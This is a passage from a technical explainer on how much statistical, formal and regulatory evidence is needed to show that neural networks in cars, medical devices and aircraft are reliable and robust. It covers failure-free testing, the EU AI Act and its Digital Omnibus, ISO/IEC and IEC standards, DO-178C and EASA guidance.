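These are minimum figures. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$. A system whose true failure rate equals the target has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target.

The rule assumes the hours are independent trials. A hundred hours on the same sunny commute provide much less information than a hundred hours on different roads. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a system that has just failed will fail again on the next run.

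The test conditions must also represent the operational design domain (ODD), and the system must stay the same throughout testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. Taken strictly, this means a carmaker that retrains the network after 20 million hours of testing must restart the count from zero.

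Finally, someone has to notice every failure, which can be hard even with complete recordings. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can override a car's planned action. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how they model other road users.

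### From hours to images

A camera network makes a decision for each image, so a developer may want to convert an hourly target into a target per image. At 10 images a second, there are 36,000 images in an hour. If images fail independently and every failure counts, a target of $10^{-7}$ per hour becomes

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{36{,}000} \approx 3 \times 10^{-12} \text{ per image}.$$

By the zero-failure rule, the carmaker's system would have to classify about 1.1 trillion images without an error, the number the camera takes in 30 million hours. A thousand chips that each classify 10,000 images a second could process them in 30 hours. But someone would first have to collect a trillion independent images, and checking the labels at one second each would take 34,000 years of work.

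Butler and Finelli (1993) found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that faster testing helps mainly with systems that receive inputs infrequently. For a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight and a test time of 0.1 seconds per input, the expected time to the first failure is 16 days if the system receives one input a month, but 1.14 million years if it receives ten a second.

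The conversion also fails because errors on successive images are not independent. If low sun hides a traffic light in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose the network misclassifies one image in a thousand, and the car makes a dangerous mistake only after five misclassifications in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of five in a row would be $10^{-15}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ per hour, which easily meets the target. But if the network's 36 errors an hour come in runs of six, the car makes six dangerous mistakes an hour. The error rate per image is the same in both cases, so the carmaker also has to measure how long errors last.

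### The classic limits

Developers normally repair the faults that testing reveals, and would like the improvement to count as evidence of reliability. *Reliability growth models* fit a curve to the falling failure rate and predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

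Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not reduce the testing needed, because testing cannot confirm that separately written programs fail independently. If three such programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But if two of them failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs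 and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If an assessor has no prior opinion and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

The odds of surviving another $t_0$ hours are therefore even. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor must first observe a billion failure-free hours. A good track record helps little. If ten products from the same development process have all met the target, an assessor with no other information should still give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing it.

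The best-known calculation for road vehicles is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It compares autonomous vehicles with human drivers in the United States, using 2013 rates per 100 million miles.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
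| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, covering the three distances for deaths would take about 12.5, 400 and 500 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show before release that the cars are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, so a large operator could collect this evidence from cars already in service. The result would apply to a single software version only if the operator did not change the software during those months.

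Testing can still support more modest targets. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidance for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 successful, representative demands would support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that quantification will not always be practical, but argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore also argues that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

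### Ways to reduce the testing

*Conservative Bayesian inference* takes account of evidence that exists before testing begins. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify a full prior distribution for the failure rate, and a convenient but unjustified choice can make the result too optimistic. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

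Suppose that design reviews and proofs make an assessor 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $10^{-8}$ per hour, and the target is $10^{-7}$. The least favourable belief puts the 90% exactly at $10^{-8}$ and the other 10% just above $10^{-7}$. In general, with prior confidence $\theta$ in a rate of at most $\epsilon$, the confidence that the system meets a target $p$ after $n$ failure-free hours is at least

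$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

The table shows how many hours bring this figure up to 95%.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most $10^{-8}$ | Failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence in $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise finds that the method could make testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high. In the last row, however, testing adds only one percentage point, so the argument depends almost entirely on the 94% prior confidence, which needs its own justification. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests that evidence about the development and verification of a vehicle's safety subsystems could support that confidence. A robustness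 certificate might also contribute, but there is no established way to convert one into a probability.

The test record must also distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad find that records showing when a classifier failed but not which kind of error it made can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

*Rare-event simulation* can save time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for the difference, a technique called *importance sampling*. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in low sun once in a million hours of driving. Engineers simulate 10,000 versions of this scene, and the car fails in 500. The estimated contribution to the failure rate is $0.05 \times 10^{-6} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. If they simulated the scene only as often as it occurs, they would expect to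 need 20 million hours of simulated driving for each such failure.

The sampling error in this example is only about 9%, but the result is less accurate than that. If the scene occurs ten times as often as assumed, its true contribution is ten times as large. The simulator may also render glare inaccurately, and the estimate leaves out dangerous scenes that nobody thought to include. Salako and Muhammad note that these methods typically require validated models. Validating a simulator for rare scenes requires real recordings of those scenes, which are scarce.

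Evidence from earlier versions could keep each update from resetting the count to zero. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to carry over earlier safe operation, provided the assessor can justify some confidence that the change made the system no worse. Littlewood and Strigini accept such arguments when changes are small and engineers understand how they affect the whole system. Those conditions are hard to meet when a neural network is retrained, because every weight may change. Le and Cao's experiment is a reason for caution, because networks that differed only in their training seed had nearly the same accuracy but very different certified shares.

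### Bounding failures under random disturbances

A developer can also apply the zero-failure rule to disturbances of a single image. *Probabilistic robustness* means that a random disturbance changes the answer with a probability of at most $\delta$:

$$P_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x') \ne f(x)\big] \le \delta$$

Here $D$ is a probability distribution over the perturbation set, such as random noise in every pixel. If 3 million random copies of an image all receive the same answer, the probability of a change is below $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence. At one millisecond per copy, this takes 50 minutes and requires no access to the weights. The result is weaker than a certificate because it allows some members of the set to cause errors. But it is more precise than a list of passed tests, because it gives a bound and a confidence level. (Randomized smoothing also samples random noise, but a valid certificate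 from it covers every change within the radius.)

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose this kind of evidence as a basis for regulation. They object that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks demand acceptable risk without giving a number for it. Their framework works as follows:

1. The regulator publicly fixes the acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and the range of disturbances that the claim must cover.
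2. The developer draws random images from one category, such as pedestrians, and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
3. For each image, a tool called RoMA creates random disturbed copies and records the highest score that any wrong class receives.
4. RoMA tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability of an error.
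5. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over the images and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.
6. The network passes if the resulting upper bound is no greater than $\delta$.

Fixing $\delta$ in advance prevents a developer from choosing a threshold that suits the result. An outside laboratory can repeat the test without seeing the weights. Levy and Perl also report that RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. If they mean percentage points, as they do in a similar comparison on text, the error could be up to ten million times a target of $10^{-9}$.

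The paper illustrates the framework with an emergency braking system and a failure-rate target of $10^{-9}$ per hour, which it divides among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. It reports no measured result, and the example has several problems.

The target is a failure rate per hour, but the test estimates the probability of an error per disturbed image. At 10 images a second and with independent errors, a probability of $10^{-9}$ per image would give about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ errors per hour, 36,000 times the target.

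Hoeffding's inequality also requires an impractical number of images. At 99% confidence, the margin for $n$ images is $\sqrt{\ln(100)/2n}$. With a million images the margin is 0.15%, so the upper bound is at least 0.15% even if no disturbance causes an error. A margin of $10^{-9}$ would take about $2 \times 10^{18}$ images. The zero-failure rule would need 4.6 billion trials for an upper bound of $10^{-9}$ at the same confidence.

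The normal curve in step 4 can give very small probabilities from few samples, but only by extrapolation. A probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the mean, but 1,000 samples rarely include a score more than four standard deviations above it. A goodness-of-fit test on those samples therefore provides almost no evidence that the curve is accurate at six standard deviations, where the probability is calculated.

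The framework excludes conditions outside the agreed range, for which Levy and Perl propose a runtime monitor. It also leaves out mistakes on undisturbed images, because step 2 discards misclassified images. In the carmaker's example, step 2 discards 100 of the 1,000 test images.

### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attackers, and a toy example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in an image may change by up to 2 brightness steps, and a classifier errs if their sum rises by more than 800. If every change from −2 to 2 is equally likely, the sum has a standard deviation of about 78 steps. A rise of 800 is then more than ten standard deviations and has a probability of around $10^{-24}$, so no feasible amount of random sampling would find it.

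An attacker only has to add one step to each of 801 numbers, which is well within the limit. A gradient attack would find this change immediately because each increase moves the sum in the same direction. Random changes to the same numbers mostly cancel out.

### Certified accuracy and rare failures

A certificate does cover an attacker who stays within the perturbation set, but the carmaker has certificates for only 62% of the test images. The target is one failure in ten million hours. If the road images resemble the test set, then at 10 images a second, nearly 14,000 images an hour would have no guarantee. About 3,600 of those would be wrong even without a disturbance.

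Suppose, very generously, that the certified share applies to 62% of driving time, that disturbances never leave the perturbation set, and that a correct classification always prevents a failure. If the failure rate in the remaining time is $q$ per hour, the overall rate is

$$0.62 \times 0 + 0.38 \times q.$$

To keep this below $10^{-7}$, the carmaker must show that $q$ is below about $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Testers who could identify the uncertified scenes and drive only in those would need 11 million failure-free hours instead of 30 million. In ordinary driving, only 38% of the hours would count, so they would again need 30 million.

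A much higher certified accuracy would help, but a small test set cannot show that it is high enough. Even if all 1,000 test images had certificates, by the zero-failure rule up to 0.3% of images on the road, or more than 100 an hour, could still lack one.

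## What do the EU AI Act and cross-sector standards ask for?

Certificates, attacks and test drives can measure robustness, but they don't determine how much is enough. The EU's broadest law on this question is the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which applies to AI systems in most industries. It imposes detailed technical requirements on systems it classes as *high-risk*, including those in Article 15 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

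### Article 15

Suppose a company sells a neural network that marks possible tumours on lung scans, and the Act classes it as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, requires the network to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the company must state the network's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the company tested.

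Article 15 covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A developer may achieve this through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan, so the network itself does not have to withstand every disturbance.

Systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make the model err. This description sets no limit on the size of the change, so it covers tape on a road sign as well as tiny pixel changes. Because the measures are required only "where appropriate", a company whose software runs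 only on a closed hospital network could argue that attackers cannot realistically reach the scans and that the measures are therefore unnecessary.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no method of proof. A company could submit certificates, attack results, field tests or a mixture. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but only "as appropriate".

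The wording also gives no guidance on how to balance accuracy against robustness. For example, a tumour detector with certified training might be more robust but miss more tumours on ordinary scans. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with the terms used in machine-learning research.

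### Which products Article 15 reaches

Annex I of the Act lists existing EU product laws in Sections A and B, with medical-device law in Section A. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body, called a *notified body*, to assess that product. Article 15 then applies directly, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its normal assessment of the device.

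Section B lists the aviation and road-vehicle laws. Only a few articles of the Act, not including Article 15, apply to products under these laws. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under them. The carmaker from the earlier sections will therefore have to show compliance with any vehicle rules that draw on Article 15, but not with the article itself. The same applies to aircraft manufacturers, for whom EASA is drafting detailed guidance.

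A duty to take the Act's requirements into account is weaker than a duty to copy them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Section B laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect those in the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus sets no such deadline for aircraft or road vehicles, but it lets member states allow real-world trials of Section B systems to check them against the Act's requirements.

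### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but postponed the date from which developers must comply. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The Omnibus attributes the postponement to delays in producing standards and in setting up the national authorities that are to enforce the Act.

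If the lung-scan company lawfully sells one unit before August 2028, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The company will therefore need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change, because retraining can alter a network's robustness even if its accuracy stays the same.

Article 15 may also apply only partly to medical devices. The Commission can now limit specific requirements, including those in Article 15, where a law in Section A gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte stresses in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that no requirement lapses automatically. In December 2025, as part of a separate revision of device law, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B. Article 15 would then no longer apply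 to them directly.

Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This shortcut will rarely help in these three sectors because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, type-approved motor vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own security rules.

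### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write technical standards that fill in the details of legal phrases like "appropriate level". If the Commission then publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that products that follow the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*.

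With the presumption, the lung-scan company would mainly have to show that it followed the standard, rather than persuade the notified body that its perturbation set and results are appropriate. Following the standard is voluntary, so the company may use another method and justify it. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, and an authority can still act against a product that turns out to be unsafe.

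The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity among the areas for which the Commission has requested standards. Neither area has a finished standard yet. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists EN 18286, a quality management standard, as published. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), EN 18286 becomes applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It concerns how a company organises its work, so following it would not create a presumption that a network is robust.

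The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is at an earlier stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that CEN submitted it on 7 May 2026 to *enquiry*, the stage at which national members and other interested parties comment. Submission had been planned for 27 August 2025. The Commission has not yet given the draft harmonised status.

The plans for robustness are harder to follow. An earlier edition of Portail Qualité's data sheet listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on "Accuracy and robustness", but by July 2026 the sheet gave its subject as transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, shows that work on a separate Part 4 began on 4 August 2026, but that part's title mentions only accuracy. None of these lists includes a separate part on robustness. The drafters may add one or cover robustness in another part, but developers cannot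 yet rely on either.

Haste may also affect the first editions of the AI Act standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that these standards could skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. If they do, the drafters will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A first edition could therefore give a presumption of conformity even though experts have already pointed out problems in it.

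Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers will not benefit directly from this presumption, because the article that creates it does not apply to Section B products. The Omnibus made a temporary exception for machinery but not for vehicles or aircraft.

### ISO/IEC 24029

An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, already covers the robustness of neural networks specifically. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts the methods of assessment into three groups:

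- *Statistical methods* measure performance on a set of data, such as accuracy on noisy images.
- *Formal methods* prove a mathematical property over a set of inputs.
- *Empirical methods* rely on trials, observation and expert judgement, such as driving a car in fog.

Empirical robustness, as defined at the start, uses both statistical and empirical methods. Randomized smoothing does not fit neatly into any one group because it combines a mathematical proof with statistical sampling.

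Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) explains how to use formal methods. These include solvers and abstract interpretation, a general technique that covers bound propagation.

Standards distinguish between requirements, which they express with "shall", and recommendations, which they express with "should". Under the requirements in Part 2, a developer must:

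- describe the domain, meaning the set of possible inputs, by clearly defined attributes;
- state a *stability property*, such as an unchanged label, to prove that the network still works on noisy inputs;
- specify the input values, the output values and the stability expected;
- compare the stability of two networks only if they perform the same task, and only for the same domain and the same objective.

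By contrast, Part 2 only recommends that the training data represent the data expected in use. It also recommends, but does not require, a stability criterion for classification and other decisions by neural networks.

The carmaker could meet these requirements for each of its 620 certificates. The input values are all images within 2 brightness steps of the stored image, the output values are the three colours, and the property is that the answer does not change. A limit of a hundredth of a step would also meet the requirements, but it would be far easier to certify and practically worthless. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that a guarantee for one test image does not extend to others.

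ISO and IEC also began work on a Part 3, on statistical methods. Portail Qualité's July 2026 sheet lists the series as published but doesn't name its parts, so it is unclear whether Part 3 has been published. The series is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and following it does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

### Functional safety and neural networks

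*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system, such as an emergency stop, working correctly. The general standard for it, IEC 61508, grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. Its software part also grades techniques by how strongly it recommends them at each level. The table shows the 2010 edition's failure rates for functions in continuous use and its advice on using formal proof to verify software.

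| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | No recommendation |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | Recommended |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | Highly recommended |

A developer can leave out even a "highly recommended" technique, but has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. The proof in question is also broader than a robustness certificate, because it shows that a program meets its specification. The carmaker's certificates show only that the answers for 620 images stay the same when the images change slightly.

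The 2010 edition predates the widespread use of deep neural networks. It mentions artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults, and advises against using it for that purpose at SIL 2 and above. This advice does not directly address image classifiers, but it gives a cautious assessor little reason to accept one.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers more specific help. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle Class I with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can still identify the properties the system needs and methods for achieving them. For Class III, they cannot identify such properties and methods. The report also considers how the product uses the AI, since a network that decides when to brake needs stronger evidence than one that engineers use only during design. It describes safeguards such as a supervising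 function that keeps the system within safe limits.

A camera network would probably belong in Class II if its developer can specify the properties it needs, such as robustness, and in Class III otherwise. The report does not set a certified accuracy for each SIL, and because it is a technical report, it gives guidance, not requirements.

Its planned successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. A technical specification can contain requirements, so this series could be stricter. Carmakers have their own document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800.

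### What remains for the assessor

Since none of these texts specifies the perturbation set, the lung-scan company has to propose one. Scans vary with the scanner's noise, the patient's position and the software that processes the image. ISO/IEC 24029-2 mentions such variations in medical images but does not specify which ones a developer must cover. If the company certifies robustness to small pixel changes, which verifiers handle fairly well, but leaves out small rotations, which may be more common in hospitals, the notified body has to recognise the omission.

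The size of the set can decide the result. In Le and Cao's experiment, raising the limit by a third lowered the average digit network's score from well above a passing score of 50% to well below it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 would allow a developer to state either limit. A medically justified limit would come from measurements, such as how much repeated scans of the same patient differ.

The passing score also depends on the consequences of an error. A score of 62% might be acceptable if a radiologist examines every scan, but not if the software decides which scans a radiologist sees. The passing score should also depend on whether the test measures certified accuracy or accuracy under attack and, for accuracy under attack, how hard the testers tried to make the system fail. Article 15 sensibly allows different passing scores for different products, but two notified bodies could also set different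 scores for the same product.

Notified bodies for medical devices are still preparing to assess the AI requirements. Under the European Union's Omnibus, they may do so if they have shown suitable competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before Article 15 starts to apply to devices.

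## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

EASA and the FAA have not set how much robustness evidence a neural network needs. They judge each application separately and are starting with systems whose failure would do limited harm. The first step is to determine the system's assurance level, as with any other aircraft system.

### Severity and assurance levels

Suppose a company has a neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot. Its engineers list the possible failures, such as a missed aircraft or a false alarm, and put each into one of five severity classes. For large aeroplanes, each class has a probability target and a *design assurance level* (DAL).

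| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much more work for the crew | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ | D |
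| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The figure for minor failures is only a reference value, and applicants do not have to support it with a calculation. The last two columns are separate requirements, because a software level is not a failure rate.

Missing another aircraft might count as a minor failure if the pilot still keeps a full lookout, and as a catastrophic one if the aircraft steers itself using the camera. The type of aircraft matters too. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA suggests that DAL D may be appropriate on a small drone even for systems that could lead to loss of control.

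### What DO-178C and DO-333 require

Both authorities accept DO-178C (2011) as a means of compliance for aircraft software. It lists objectives, and higher software levels require more of them. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

| DAL | Objectives | With an independent check | Code coverage that the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and conditions |
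| B | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

At DAL D, the company tests the program against its high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. From DAL C upwards, it also writes low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code, and tests the program against them. These tests include abnormal inputs, such as a value outside the permitted range. DO-178C calls this robustness testing, but it does not involve a perturbation set in the sense used here.

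The company then measures *structural coverage*, the share of the code that its tests have exercised. Statement coverage means every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means every decision has come out both true and false. The strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For the rule "sound the alarm if the other aircraft is close and approaching", it is enough to test with both conditions true, with only the first true, and with only the second true. If the tests never reach some of the code, usually a test is missing or that code serves no requirement.

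DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, lets developers use mathematical proofs to meet some of the objectives they normally meet by testing. A proof that the alarm rule works for every distance and speed can replace the tests of that rule, because the tests would cover only a sample of those cases. Airbus replaced some tests of small software units on the A380 with proofs before DO-333 existed.

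The applicant must justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold. Coverage measurements make little sense without tests, so the applicant must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. If the proof concerns the source code, the applicant must also show that compilation preserved the proven property. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are always needed, because a proof about code cannot reveal a wrongly connected sensor.

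### Why code coverage reveals little about weights

The toy network from the section on certificates computed

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad y = h_2 - 2h_1,$$

and $y$ had to stay positive for $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 and $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0.7. As a program, this is a little arithmetic plus one shared ReLU function, which contains a single decision: is the sum positive?

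The test $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0.2$ makes the first sum −0.2 and the second 0.2, so this one test runs every statement and takes the decision both ways. Because the decision has only one condition, the test also achieves MC/DC, the DAL A criterion. The output is 0.2, which is correct.

Suppose training had produced a weight of −20 instead of −2. The same test would still output 0.2 and reach full coverage, but at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, the output would be $0.7 - 20 \times 0.3 = -5.3$ instead of 0.1. Full coverage doesn't reveal this fault because coverage measures only which code has run, and the fault is in the value of a weight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make the same point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* about real networks, for which a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

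Traceability has a similar weakness. In ordinary software, a reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves, but no requirement mentions the weight −2. The company can trace the multiplication to the mathematical description of the network. This helps to show that the program computes the trained function, but not that the trained function is right. DO-333 has the same limit. It suits a proof that the code computes the network correctly, but any proof needs a precise requirement, and nobody can write one that defines every image of an aircraft.

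### EASA's objectives for trained networks

EASA's *Concept Paper* Issue 2, from March 2024, extends development assurance to machine learning. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2), and excludes systems that keep learning in operation. It is guidance, but EASA already uses it to write special conditions for early applicants, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. In it, EASA also asks applicants to trace their data sets back to the source data, which partly makes up for the lost link between requirements and code.

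Each objective comes with "anticipated" means of compliance. The table lists those closest to robustness. "LM" stands for learning management and "IMP" for implementation.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Methods that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Examine the effect of changed training data, wrong labels, random starting weights and training settings |
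| LM-12 | Verify that the trained model is stable throughout the ODD | Verification cases with expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, in normal and rare conditions |
| LM-13 | Verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions | Test cases with bad weather, inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial inputs; possibly formal methods |
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds | Statistical learning theory, or a large test set |
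| LM-14 | Verify those bounds | Evidence from the test set |
| IMP-06 | Verify that implementation has not harmed the model's defined properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods |

None of these objectives includes a passing score. The applicant sets the metrics for stability and robustness, and their acceptable levels, under a separate objective, LM-02. EASA says these levels generally depend on the use.

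#### Stability of learning and of the model

LM-11 concerns the training procedure. The company could train its network ten times with different seeds, then do the same with some wrong labels or missing images. Le and Cao's experiment showed that comparing only accuracy could be falsely reassuring, so the company should compare the robustness metrics too.

LM-12 concerns the one set of weights the company has chosen. EASA wants the disturbances to represent the ODD, so measured camera noise would be more relevant than a fixed limit of 2 brightness steps. The images must also cover the whole ODD, including *edge cases*, in which one condition is rare, and *corner cases*, in which several rare conditions coincide. Certificates can strengthen this evidence, but each applies to only one image.

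#### Robustness in adverse conditions

For LM-13, EASA anticipates test cases from difficult conditions inside the ODD, such as snow or fog, test cases from outside the ODD, and adversarial test cases. It defines adversarial cases broadly, as those that do not follow from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. An optimised pixel pattern would qualify, and so might a flock of birds that resembles an aircraft.

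EASA does not specify which attacks to run or a minimum effort for them, so a company that ran one badly configured attack could claim to have included adversarial cases. This is a serious omission because better attacks have often broken published defences.

EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13, but describes them as "limited to local evaluations" in the current state of research. This is accurate for camera networks, where each proof covers only inputs close to one image. EASA suggests using optimisation-based tools to find adversarial inputs, adding these to the data and retraining the network. This uses a verifier only as a strong attack and makes no use of its proofs. Retraining changes the weights, so the company would have to repeat the stability and robustness checks. EASA warns that going back to an earlier step may also invalidate the test set, and the company would then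 need a new one.

#### Generalisation bounds

A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a model may do in operation than in development. The classical version in EASA's guidance is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $G$ is the gap between the two error rates, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how complex a pattern the type of model can fit.

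Suppose $d$ is 1 million, which is modest for an image network, and the company has 10 million training images. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.55, so a network that makes no errors on its training images might still misclassify up to 55% of images in operation. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the company would need about 124 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

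As an alternative, EASA mentions bounds from a test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, 15,000 independent test images are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point higher than the measured one. This is much more practical, but the result is an error rate per image, many orders of magnitude coarser than a target of $10^{-5}$ per hour, and distribution shift can invalidate it.

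Under LM-14, the company should then verify its bound with the test set. If the bound came from that test set, checking it on the same images adds no evidence, so the company should keep a second test set for the check.

#### Preserving properties on the aircraft

For IMP-06, the company first lists the properties that the network must keep when it is converted for the aircraft's computer. EASA expects that verifying them will require specific methods, such as formal ones. This is stronger than its wording on LM-13.

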